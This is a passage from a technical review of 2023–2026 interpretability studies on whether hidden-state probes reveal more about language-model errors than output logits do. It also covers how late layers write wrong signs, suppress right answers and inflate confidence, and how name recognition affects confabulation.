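|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin's AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe's AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The largest model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. Reading the margin avoids this problem.

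A probe with only a small advantage in AUC can still correct some of the model's errors. Qwen3-4B answered 82 trials wrongly, and the probe was right on 63% of them, or about 52. But the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, so it must also have been wrong on about 30 trials that the model answered correctly. Replacing the model's answers with the probe's would have produced a net gain of about 22 correct answers.

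### What the text and the question give away

Most answers give a reader more to go on than a single YES or NO. Villuri and colleagues also had models write the conclusions themselves, which two other language models then judged. For the 4B model, ten simple features of the text, such as its length, format and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.947 in a transfer test. The hidden-state probe reached 0.818, and combining it with the text features brought no improvement. The models often failed by writing fragments, which any reader could see. Before the answer began, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted correctness better than every probe.

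The grading method can also create a signal. When the researchers graded answers by keyword overlap instead, the probe and the text features did about equally well. Keyword overlap depends on wording, so a probe can predict the grade by detecting the wording. The judges accepted 5.5% of the answers under strict grading, compared with 15.7% under keyword overlap.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) controls for difficulty more directly by including each question's category in its baselines. Models answered 62% of questions correctly in the easiest category and 20% in the hardest. Hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by 2.4 percentage points over the best baseline, a gain within the variation between test sets. On the obscure questions, they made predictions 2.5 points worse.

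The same study found that hidden states did reveal whether a model would refuse to answer or make something up. Its explanation is that refusing is the model's own decision, so the hidden states that produce the decision must contain it. But correctness depends on how the answer relates to the world, and a model can write an answer without representing that relation anywhere.

Another way to control for difficulty is to test whether a second model's hidden states can predict the first model's mistakes. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to several models and recorded their hidden states at the end of the question, before any answer. For each model, they trained probes to predict whether it would answer correctly, one using its own hidden states and others using those of different models. Another model's hidden states can show that a question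 is hard, but not whether the first model is about to retrieve the right fact.

On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states had no general advantage over other models' hidden states. In comparisons of four models on TriviaQA, the difference in AUC ranged from −0.010 to +0.018. The researchers suspected that agreement between models was hiding an advantage, since pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. They therefore tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. Each model's own hidden states then had an advantage of 0.015 to 0.034 on TriviaQA. On the mathematics problems in MATH, the other models' hidden states were slightly better in all four cases.

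The factual advantage is statistically significant but of little practical use. Gemma had the largest advantage, and the published figures imply an AUC of about 0.53 for its own hidden states and 0.50 for the best alternative. Selecting questions where the two models disagree may also exaggerate the advantage, because any signs of the other model's own success in its hidden states would be misleading on those questions.

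Ashuach and colleagues also compared layers and found that the advantage on factual questions was close to zero in the early layers, became reliable between 25% and 40% of the way through the model, and grew towards the end. This supports reading hidden states, but it doesn't favour the middle layers over the late ones.

### Against a stronger baseline

Li and colleagues built the most complete output baseline among these studies. It combined the answer, its format, its full text or the text of the chosen option, the prompt, and signals from the generation process. These signals included token probabilities and how well repeated answers to the same question agreed. They took hidden states from a layer 70% of the way through each model and fixed this depth in advance, so their results don't benefit from picking the best layer afterwards.

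They used two cybersecurity tasks. In the recall task, a model had to give the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a number that didn't exist. The other task was a multiple-choice test. The table gives the AUCs for detecting wrong answers.

| Model and task | Output baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
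| Qwen2.5-7B, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

Hidden states did best on their own in the recall task, but they added the least there because the catalogue number a model wrote was almost enough to identify its errors. For Qwen, that number alone gave an AUC of 0.9826, probably in part because the same numbers could appear in the training and test data. Multiple choice left more room for improvement. A gain of 0.0596 means that, out of 100 pairs of a wrong and a right answer, the combined classifier correctly ranked about six more than the baseline did.

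Some of that gain came from gaps in the baseline. Llama usually explained its choice, but the main baseline included only the text of the chosen option. Adding the full response raised the baseline to 0.7689 and reduced the gain from hidden states to 0.0387. For Qwen, removing the generation signals increased the gain from 0.029 to 0.257, but only because the baseline dropped to 0.568. The combined classifier's score also fell, from 0.849 to 0.825. A study that used the weaker baseline could therefore have reported a gain almost nine times as large, even though its detector was less accurate.

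A baseline can also look weak because it uses the probability of the wrong token. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) describes this fault in a software library that asks a model whether its own answer is true. The library reads the probability of the word "True", but on 500 trivia questions Qwen3 models tended to write the label of the option instead. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, the library's confidence scores averaged −0.01, and reading the probability of the right label raised the average to 0.76. Almost any probe would seem to reveal hidden knowledge if it were compared with the faulty scores.

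How researchers score multiple-choice answers also matters. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) subtracted the average hidden state for wrong answers from the average for right ones, and used the resulting direction to choose between options. On science questions and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, choosing by this direction gave the right answer more often than choosing by a score based on the model's output probabilities.

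That score measured the probability the model assigned to each answer's text after the question, adjusted for length. Unusual wording can lower a right answer's score. Researchers can instead show the model all the options together, each labeled with a letter, and compare the letters' logits. These logits might identify right answers as well as the hidden states do, or better, so hidden states that beat the first score don't necessarily contain more information than the output.

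The direction's advantage was largest on TruthfulQA, but a direction fitted to examples from this test could reflect how its true answers are typically worded. Scoring the answers without their questions, as in the maze control, would show how much of the advantage comes from wording.

Even the logits of the candidate answers may omit some of the information in the output, because other tokens' logits can carry more. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed three vision-language models pictures of simple objects and asked them to say in one word whether a particular object was present. The researchers then trained probes to recover other facts about the picture from the hidden states or from a limited number of final logits.

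A probe on Qwen3-VL-8B's two highest logits, in practice those of "yes" and "no", identified the object's colour 14% of the time, compared with 12% for guessing. With roughly 30 to 40 logits, accuracy rose to 84%, compared with 85% for the best hidden layer. Other facts required more logits. Accuracy for the object's material was 62% with the same number and 82% with 15 times as many, compared with 84% for the best hidden layer.

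The probes were still less accurate with logits when they estimated how many other objects were in the picture. Their average error was 0.84 objects with the largest set of logits and 0.60 with the best hidden layer. Many commercial services provide only the 20 highest logits for each answer, and with those, accuracy for colour never exceeded 48%. Fedzechkina and colleagues' results show that a fact missing from the answer, and even from its margin, may still be in the output. However, they tested facts about pictures, not errors, so their results don't show that a larger set of logits would detect more wrong answers.

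### A remainder that varies between models

Most of these studies compare hidden states with the output. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, also tested whether an earlier layer provides any information beyond the final state. The probes predicted the loss on each token, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Carmichael measured how closely a probe's score followed the loss, then removed the part that the model's confidence (the probability of its top choice) could explain.

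In GPT-2, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289. This calculation also controlled for the size of the hidden state, which made almost no difference. Across 14 models, the controls removed between 43.8% and 75.8% of the correlation, with an average of 60.3%. When Carmichael also controlled for how widely GPT-2 spread its probability over the vocabulary, the correlation for GPT-2 fell further, to 0.211.

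To compare with the final layer, Carmichael trained a small network to predict the loss from the final state and also removed whatever that network could explain. In GPT-2, a correlation of 0.140 remained at layer 8 of 12. In Qwen 2.5 7B, some correlation remained even with larger networks. An earlier layer can therefore hold a usable signal that is lost, or harder to extract, by the final layer. The size of the remaining correlation depends heavily on the model.

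| Model | Layers | Attention heads per layer | Correlation after controlling for confidence | After also controlling for the final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 32 | 0.240 | 0.110 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 32 | 0.286 | 0.120 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 0.093 | −0.002 |
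| Mistral 7B | 32 | 32 | 0.313 | 0.156 |

Among the Pythia models, which share a training method, the signal nearly disappeared only in those with 24 layers and 16 heads. Carmichael can't tell which of the two numbers matters, because no other Pythia model in the study has 24 layers or 16 heads. Architecture can't be the whole explanation, despite the paper's title. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers, number of heads and hidden state length, yet only Mistral kept the signal. In Pythia-1.4B, the signal was present early in training and later vanished while the model's predictions kept improving.

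The practical benefit was small even where the signal survived. When the probe and the confidence score each flagged 10% of GPT-2's tokens, 10.8% of all errors were caught by the probe but missed by the confidence score. Choosing tokens at random would have caught 8.1%. The figure was 9.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, which had almost no signal left, and 9.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Carmichael also defined "error" loosely, counting every token with a loss above the median, even though a surprising next word is often correct.

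### What both sides can accept

Those who favour the intermediate layers are right that a model's written answers can conceal what it has computed, but much of this information is often still in the logits, as those who favour the final layer argue, and recovering it may take only a new threshold. To show that a model has hidden knowledge, a study therefore needs to compare its results with what can be predicted from well-chosen logits, the full text and the difficulty of the question. The earlier comparisons by Gekhman and colleagues and by Orgad and colleagues included output scores, but neither included all of these controls.

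How much earlier layers reveal beyond the output varies by task and model. The difference was negligible for made-up catalogue numbers, larger for multiple-choice questions and short mazes, and almost absent in some models. An intermediate layer that reveals more than the output is not necessarily a better place to diagnose errors, because the final state may contain the same information in a direction that the margin ignores. Only a probe on the final state can rule this out. Carmichael's test comes closest to doing so, but it concerns surprising tokens, not false answers. In Di Cicco's study of computer programs, a probe on the final layer did almost as well as one on an earlier layer.

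Some errors may escape both methods. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2026), Cheang, Chan and colleagues distinguish hallucinations that draw on what a model has learned about a subject from those that don't. The first kind has hidden states that largely overlap with those of true answers, so the usual detectors fail. The second kind has distinctive hidden states and is easy to detect. Giving "Sydney" as the capital of Australia could be an error of the first kind, since the model has learned a strong and mostly accurate association between Sydney and Australia. Carmichael found a similar limit with fluent falsehoods from TruthfulQA, on which the probes had AUCs of 0.499, 0.556 and 0.568 in three models.

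## Mistakes made in the late layers

An analysis that stops in the middle of a model can't detect a mistake that begins later. Late layers can cause a wrong answer in three ways. They can promote the wrong token when earlier layers have favoured neither it nor the right one. They can suppress the right token after it has become the leading candidate, as in the hypothetical Model A. Or they can leave the right answer in the final state in a form that the unembedding doesn't convert into the right token.

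The margin of the right token over the wrong one after each layer helps tell these failures apart, as does a probe trained to find the right answer.

| Failure | Margin of the right token | Probe for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the wrong token | Near zero, then negative in the late layers | May find nothing |
| Suppressing the right token | Positive in the middle, then negative | Succeeds in the middle |
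| Not using the final state | Negative at the end | Succeeds on the final state |

The categories can overlap, since a suppressed answer may leave a trace in the final state.

### One wrong sign

The most detailed evidence that late layers write wrong tokens comes from Agarwal and colleagues, whose study includes the calculation that gave 323 instead of 83. They examined two tasks in which a single plus or minus sign can ruin a long solution. One was computing the determinant of a 4×4 matrix, which is a sum of four terms with alternating signs:

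det(A) = a₁·det(A₁) − a₂·det(A₂) + a₃·det(A₃) − a₄·det(A₄)

In the case that came to 323, Qwen-2.5-72B wrote a minus before the third term. The term should have contributed −120 but contributed +120, and the difference of 240 is the whole error. The other task was integration by parts, a rule of calculus that introduces a new minus sign each time someone applies it:

∫u dv = uv − ∫v du

Five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters solved thousands of these problems step by step. Language models then searched the wrong answers for cases where the first wrong value had the right size but the wrong sign, and people reviewed the ambiguous ones. This yielded 1,528 sign errors. The researchers also collected correct solutions and picked out a comparable sign in each.

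To find which layers a sign came from, they replayed the model's solution up to the token just before the sign. They then used the logit lens to measure the written sign's lead over the other sign after every layer. They counted a sign as late if its lead was largest in the last quarter of the layers.

When the models made sign errors with some confidence, meaning the wrong sign led by at least 2 logits at the end, most of the errors arose in the late layers. The late share ranged from 72% in Gemma-3-27B to 97% in Phi-4 for determinants, and from 70% to 100% for integration. The 2-logit condition excluded 377 of the 1,080 determinant errors.

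Correct signs also mostly peaked late, except in Gemma on determinants, where only 36% did. In a separate test with 48 plain subtraction problems, which the models almost always got right, the sign peaked late in four of the five models. A late peak is therefore normal for a sign and can't be used to recognise a wrong one.

### What the lens shows before the last quarter

In the determinant that came to 323, the incorrect minus sign led by 4.8 logits before the first layer ran. The lead came from the preceding token, a closing bracket whose embedding in Qwen favours a minus sign by about 4.9 logits regardless of the problem. The middle layers reversed this lead, and the minus sign regained it permanently only 95% to 99% of the way through the model.

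In the middle layers, the lens favoured a plus, which was the right sign. In Qwen's correct solutions, where it usually wrote a minus, the lens also favoured the opposite sign in the middle layers, by a median of 4.2 logits. The middle layers probably lean toward a plus regardless of the problem, so their preference here doesn't show that Qwen had worked out the right sign and then lost it.

Gemma had a different early bias: between layers 5 and 13, it tended to favour a minus sign if the text it had just generated contained minus signs. Later layers often removed this bias.

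Across the five models, 81 of the 703 confident determinant errors peaked before the last quarter. In 55 of them, the wrong sign lost its early lead and regained it late, as in the 323 case. In the other 26 (3.7% of the 703), the wrong sign took a permanent lead before the last quarter. Agarwal and colleagues count only these 26 as early decisions.

That count is probably too low, because the researchers looked for a permanent early lead only in signs that peaked early. A sign can take the lead halfway through the model and still peak near the end. In Phi-4, the median wrong sign in determinants led by 4.2 logits at the halfway point and by 11.9 at three quarters, before peaking at 22.1. In many of Phi-4's errors, the wrong sign may therefore have been well ahead before the late layers increased its lead.

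The lens may also have missed an earlier cause. The correct sign in a determinant depends on which term the model has reached, so if a middle layer lost track of the term, the lens might show nothing unusual until the late layers produced an incorrect minus sign. The results are therefore stronger evidence for which layers write the wrong sign than for why they write it.

### Stamps, amplifiers and rescue layers

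The researchers used direct logit attribution to select the two or three late layers in each model whose MLP blocks contributed most to the written sign. They then compared cases where the model wrote a plus with cases where it wrote a minus, and found different kinds of layers.

A stamp is a layer that pushes toward the same sign whatever the model writes. In Qwen, layers 75 and 78 of 80 (counting from zero) pushed toward a minus even when Qwen correctly wrote a plus. An amplifier is a layer that supports whichever sign is already ahead. The last layer of Llama-3.3-70B, layer 79, added an average of 3.0 logits to the plus when Llama wrote a plus incorrectly and 3.4 when it wrote one correctly. When Llama wrote a minus, the layer supported the minus.

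Qwen's layer 77 opposes the stamps on either side of it. Agarwal and colleagues call it a rescue layer because it pushed hardest toward a plus in the cases where Qwen wrote a plus. They suggest that Qwen goes wrong when nothing opposes its default preference for a minus. This can explain at most about half of Qwen's 206 determinant errors, since in 104 of them Qwen wrongly wrote a plus.

Every fixed stamp found favoured a minus sign. This is probably because mathematical text marks negative numbers explicitly but usually leaves positive ones unmarked, so a model learns to predict minus signs. In Qwen, the stamp at layer 78 was present before the model was trained as a chat assistant. The errors also favoured minus signs, with 1,037 wrong minuses and 491 wrong pluses across the five models.

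The same layers wrote both the right and the wrong signs. When the researchers replaced their activity in failed runs with the average from correct runs, they fixed almost none of the errors. Writing a minus sign is an error only when the problem calls for a plus, so the same activity can be right on one problem and wrong on another.

### Reversing the minus

To test whether these layers caused the errors, the researchers looked for a single direction in the hidden states that represents "minus" and changed how strongly the layers wrote along it:

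new output = m − α (m · d) d

Here m is the output of an MLP block, d is the unit vector in the minus direction, and α is the dose. A dose of 1 removes the part of the output that lies along d. A dose of 3, which gave the main results, multiplies that part by −2, so a layer that had pushed toward a minus now pushes twice as hard toward a plus.

They chose the layers, the direction and the criteria for success using 1,000 cases, then recorded their predictions before testing them on 2,253 new cases. Of the 29 predictions, 23 passed. The best result was on Llama's integration problems, where the intervention changed 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in the new cases to plus signs. The table combines both sets of cases, except for Llama's determinant errors, which come only from the new set.

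| Model | Wrong signs peaking late, determinants | Wrong minuses changed, determinants | Wrong minuses changed, integration | Correct minuses spoiled, determinants | Correct pluses spoiled, determinants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 39% | 54% | 59% | 10% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 34% | 76% | 63% | 79% |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 3% | 4% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 35% | 81% | 95% | 0% |
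| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 28% | 37% | 42% | 0% |

The effect depended on the direction, since changing the outputs by the same amount in a random direction flipped only 1 of 923 signs. But the direction represents minus signs in general, whether correct or wrong. In Llama, the intervention that changed most wrong minuses in integration also spoiled all 24 correct minuses, and in determinants it spoiled 131 of 138. In Mistral, it also spoiled most of the correct pluses.

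Phi-4's wrong signs peaked late more consistently than any other model's. In determinants, their median lead was 17.8 logits, and about 15 late layers contributed to it. But replacing the outputs of the 15 layers that contributed most with their averages lowered the lead by only 1.3 logits.

Agarwal and colleagues also suggest that this kind of intervention works better on stamps than on amplifiers. Their results for Llama don't fit this, because its last layer is the clearest amplifier in the study and its integration errors were the easiest to change. The size of the lead and the number of layers behind it look like better explanations, although only one model resisted the intervention.

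Even in the models that responded, the sign rarely depended on one layer. Removing the minus direction from a single layer had almost no effect, except in Llama's last layers. Disabling five late layers together lowered the wrong sign's lead by 4.3 logits in Llama's determinants and by 7.1 in its integrals.

### Right answers that lose out

Late layers may also suppress an answer that earlier layers have computed. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, studied this by having language models count how often a letter appears in a word, a task they are famously bad at. They gave Llama, Qwen and Gemma models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and checked whether the most probable next token was the right number. The correct answers were 1, 2 and 3 in equal proportions, so guessing would be right a third of the time, and most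 of the models did little better. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered 1, while Llama spread its answers almost evenly.

Probes applied to the last token of words not used in training identified the right count with over 80% accuracy in most layers, whether or not the model went on to answer correctly.

Some information was missing before the late layers could suppress it. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy was above 90% for single tokens in the first layers, slightly lower at the end of the word, and below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer. Many attention heads each seemed to carry a small amount of the information about the count there, and activation patching found no head that specialised in doing so.

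To find out what happened next, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens on wrong answers and measured a gap in probability:

gap = P(answer the model gave) − P(right answer)

In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap grew by about 4 percentage points in the second-to-last layer's MLP block, 9 in the last layer's attention block and 8 in the last layer's MLP block. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the late growth, about 7.5 points, came from the last MLP block. The researchers conclude that these components suppress the right answer. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

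The gap is weaker evidence of suppression than it appears. It must be positive at the end, because the researchers selected wrong answers, and close to zero in any layer where the lens gives all the numbers a low probability. It therefore has to grow somewhere, and it can grow because the wrong number's probability rises while the right one's stays the same. A fall in the right number's margin over its rivals would be stronger evidence.

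Patching gives some independent support. In Qwen2.5-3B, when the researchers inserted one late attention head's output from a run on the correct prompt, the right answer became less likely. But if a model answers 1 regardless of the word, the cause may mostly be a strong bias toward that token, as with the model whose threshold made it answer YES to every logic problem. The late layers could produce that bias without acting on the count.

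*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023), an older study, offers a clearer case of answers getting worse in later layers. The researchers gave models a few worked examples before each question, some with correct answers and some with incorrect ones. The incorrect examples might be film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative" swapped. The researchers then read a prediction from each layer.

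In the early layers, correct and incorrect examples led to similar predictions. The predictions diverged sharply at a "critical layer", after which the accuracy of the models given incorrect examples kept falling. The researchers called this decline overthinking and traced part of it to attention heads in the late layers that attend to the examples and copy their false answers. Disabling these "false induction heads" reduced the decline, which is direct evidence that late components contributed to the errors.

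This comparison avoids the main weakness of the counting study, because it measures accuracy at each layer and includes a control group with correct examples. However, copying the examples is an error only if the user wanted the truth. A user who swapped the labels on purpose would want the late heads to copy them.

### A value that the model doesn't use

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which the prompt contains the right answer and the model only has to repeat it. A typical prompt sets KEY1 to "apple", continues with filler text, sets KEY2 to "banana", adds more filler and asks for KEY1. The answer is always one of about 50 words. The researchers made the task harder by repeating the competing word throughout the filler.

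They call a wrong answer a procedural hallucination, because the model has all the information it needs but fails to follow the procedure. They distinguish answers that aren't among the 50 words from answers that are the wrong word from the list.

With stretches of 256 filler tokens, Qwen2.5-3B answered 20% of the questions correctly. In 64% of its errors, it chose a wrong word from the list. The researchers tested probes for the right word at three depths on these errors. Guessing would be right about 2% of the time.

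| Task and length of filler | Probe on the embedding | Probe on layer 18 | Probe on the final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys, 256 tokens | 2% | 8% | 74% |
| Two keys, 512 tokens | 1% | 3% | 39% |
| First of three values, 256 tokens | 2% | 4% | 35% |
| First of three values, 512 tokens | 2% | 2% | 12% |

A probe on the middle layer would have missed nearly all of this information, even in the highest-scoring setting. The word reaches the answer position late, presumably when attention copies it from the start of the prompt. This is a strong case for reading the final state with a probe instead of relying on its top token.

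It is less clear that the model ignored the information, because the right word may have been a close second. In a separate run of the same setting, the right word trailed the best wrong word on the list by an average of 1.8 logits over all trials, including correct ones. A probe trained on the task can learn to discount the competing word, which the unembedding can't do. The study doesn't report how often the right word came second, which would show how much of the probe's success could be matched using the logits.

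Karim and colleagues used activation patching to try to locate the fault. They paired each failing prompt with one that had the same keys and values but random filler, then inserted the outputs of individual attention and MLP blocks from the random-filler run into the failing run. In Qwen's instruction-tuned version, the attention output of layer 33 restored 18% of the lost margin, while the MLP outputs of layers 34 and 35, the last two, reduced the margin further (−11% and −20%). In Gemma-2-2b, the last layer's attention output restored 36%, while its MLP output reduced the margin further (−19%).

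The researchers conclude that late attention retrieves the right word and late MLP blocks corrupt it. The attention figures support the first claim. The negative figures for the MLP blocks are harder to interpret, because they mean that the output from the random-filler run was worse for the right word than the failing run's own output. So these blocks did not make the failing run worse. They may instead suppress the leading answer, as some late MLP blocks did in the study of the Hydra effect.

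If so, the two runs differed mainly in what late attention retrieved, and some of these errors are cases of writing the wrong word. The model would have received too much of "banana" and too little of "apple", but still enough of "apple" for a probe to detect.

With filler stretches of 1,024 tokens, repeating the right value in the prompt every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. This is useful in practice, but it doesn't test the account of the late layers, because the repetition also puts the answer much closer to the question.

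### Confidence added at the end

Late layers also affect how sure a model appears to be. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models, trained only to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions. They asked 22,267 factual questions and counted the wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. The instruction-tuned versions made 10 to 35 times as many of these confident errors. Mistral-7B's count, for example, rose from 97 to 1,366.

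The researchers then used the logit lens to measure the margin between the top token and the runner-up at each layer. In Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, the margin stayed at 0.3 logits or less up to layer 26 and then grew past 4 within three layers. The researchers describe the last two to four layers of instruction-tuned models as margin amplifiers. The increase was nearly the same for right and wrong answers, so a large final margin was a poor indicator of whether an answer was true.

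The selection of answers explains part of this similarity. The comparison included only right and wrong answers that had reached a probability of 0.95. A token with that probability leads every rival by at least ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9 logits, so both groups were bound to end with wide margins. The increase in the number of confident errors shows what the extra training changed.

The wrong token also settled late. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, it became the top-ranked token and stayed there from layer 28.4 on average, compared with layer 27.3 for right answers. In Qwen3-8B, right and wrong answers alike settled at about layer 35 of 36.

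Huang and colleagues say that the late layers suppress the correct name, but their evidence for this is limited. When Mistral made confident errors, the first token of the correct name had a median final rank of 6 for common facts and 42 for obscure ones. A low final rank doesn't show that the late layers pushed the name down, because it may never have ranked higher. The researchers also cite probes as evidence that the hidden states don't retain the name, but those probes were trained only to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

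On that task, the trained probes did fairly well at layer 16 of two Mistral versions, well before the margin widened. They separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones with AUCs of 0.75 and 0.77. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that there is no early warning of a confident error, since the probes detected one that the logit lens missed.

The researchers trace the wide margins to preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two responses. The usual objective rewards widening the gap between the two, however large it already is. After eight passes through the training data, Mistral made 2,409 confident errors with the usual objective and 1,559 with a version that limited the gap.

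### How late is late?

"Late" usually means several layers. The layers that wrote most of the signs included the final layer in Llama, Mistral and Phi-4, but not in Qwen or Gemma. Examining only what the final layer added would have missed both of Qwen's minus stamps.

When a model settles on an answer also depends on the task. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested four small models on multiple-choice questions and looked for the layer where the model's eventual choice rose most sharply in the ranking of options. That layer was usually between 56% and 80% of the way through the model, so some of these choices emerged before the late layers. Accuracy before that layer was close to the 25% expected from guessing.

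From there to the output, Llama-3.1-8B gained another 14 to 17 percentage points in accuracy on three of the four question sets. On the fourth, SuperGPQA, its accuracy fell from 41% to 32%. Each set had only 100 questions, so this was a net loss of nine correct answers, too few to say much about late layers in general.

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) isolated the effect of the last MLP block in GPT-2 Small. Balogh sorted about 205,000 tokens by how many of seven neurons in that block were active, a sign of how predictable the next token was. The block raised the probability of the actual next token by an average of 0.187 where that token was least predictable, but lowered it by 0.020 where it was most predictable, because the block changes every prediction, including those that need no change.

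Even in that most predictable group, the block moved the actual next token into first place 7,674 times and out of it only 3,530 times, although it made the average prediction slightly worse. *Wrong Before Right* (2026) describes models whose late layers correct a preference for the wrong answer that appears in the middle layers. Disabling a late component because it causes some errors could therefore create more errors than it prevents.

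## Mistakes that begin in earlier layers

Late layers can also turn an earlier mistake into a word without adding a mistake of their own. The final margin then shows that the wrong answer scored higher than the right one, but the model made the error earlier, for instance while recognising a name or working out what a "not" applies to.

### A familiar name

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced such a mistake in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. When they asked it to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study, it apologised and said it couldn't name one with confidence.

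An analysis of the final layer would compare the model's scores for the first token of an answer and the first token of an apology. It would show that the answer token scored higher for the question about Karpathy and the apology token scored higher for the question about Batson, but not why the model treated the two questions differently.

To find out, the researchers built a replacement model, in which 30 million features stand in for the neurons of the MLP blocks. They then drew attribution graphs of how the features influenced one another and the output. They worked out the mechanism on a simpler question, which sport a person plays. The model answered "Basketball" for Michael Jordan and apologised for Michael Batkin, a name it didn't recognise. The graphs suggested four steps:

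1. Features that are active in any conversation with a user activate a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default.
2. A person's name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the name is familiar, features for that person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features.
4. These suppress the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, and the model answers.

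Step 3 doesn't happen for Batkin. It does happen for Karpathy, because the model has learned a lot about him, though more weakly than for Jordan. The mistake is that a familiar name switches off the default even when the model lacks the fact needed to answer. With the default off, a famous paper in Karpathy's field is a plausible guess.

The researchers tested this account by changing the features in the original model.

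| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Activate "known answer" features | A seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Suppress "known answer" features | Sometimes "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Activate "unknown name" features | No refusal |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Activate "known answer" features | A made-up answer |
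| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Strongly suppress "known" features | A refusal |

The third result doesn't fit the account. The changes also had to be much larger than the features' normal activity to have interesting effects. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have identified only part of the mechanism.

The replacement model copies the original's attention patterns without explaining them, and it fills the gaps between the two models with error terms that nobody can interpret. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Made-up answers are also harder to explain with attribution graphs, which normally show only active features. In the Karpathy example, the researchers needed to explain why the "can't answer" features were inactive, and they could see this only by comparing the question with others.

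Other work suggests that models recognise names fairly early. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found features that distinguish names a model can recall facts about from names it can't. These features affected whether a chat model declined to answer, and they disrupted later attention heads that normally carry facts about a person or thing to the end of the prompt. According to *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, this recognition peaked at layer 9 of the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B. In the post's own analysis, such features were spread over layers 4 to 10.

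However, a model can make up an answer even after its earlier layers have correctly identified a name as unknown. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction in the hidden states at layer 25 that perfectly separated invented names from real ones. Yet when the model was asked for the capital of "Norlandia", the logit lens at that layer gave a probability of about 99% to "Nor", the start of the invented name. The rest of the hidden state, which mostly promoted copying the name, was typically about 12 times as large as the part that detected invented names. The detecting direction even lowered the logits of tokens that begin a refusal.

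### A push to answer that builds up early

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for a more general pattern in how models come to answer questions they should decline. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable ones had no definite answer, some concerned a passage that didn't contain the answer, and some needed a document that the researchers had removed. They measured each model's preference in the final logits:

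margin = highest logit of a token that begins an answer − highest logit of a token that begins a refusal

On average, the margin favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in a Qwen model to 41% in a Gemma model.

The researchers then gave every attention head and MLP block a gate that could weaken its output. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while applying pressure first to open all the gates and then to close them. They counted a component as important if its gate resisted the pressure, as about 5% did in the median model. The important components that promoted answering were generally in earlier layers than those that promoted refusing.

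The running margin only partly supports the apparent early cause. It rose in favour of answering until about 80% of the way through the model, both when the model wrongly answered and when it correctly declined. It then fell sharply in the correct refusals but kept rising in the wrong answers until about 90%. The early layers had pushed toward an answer in both groups, and the groups differed most clearly in the late correction. Nguyen and colleagues describe this correction as too weak to overturn the earlier push in the wrong answers. One could also call these late errors, since a stronger correction at the same depth would have prevented them.

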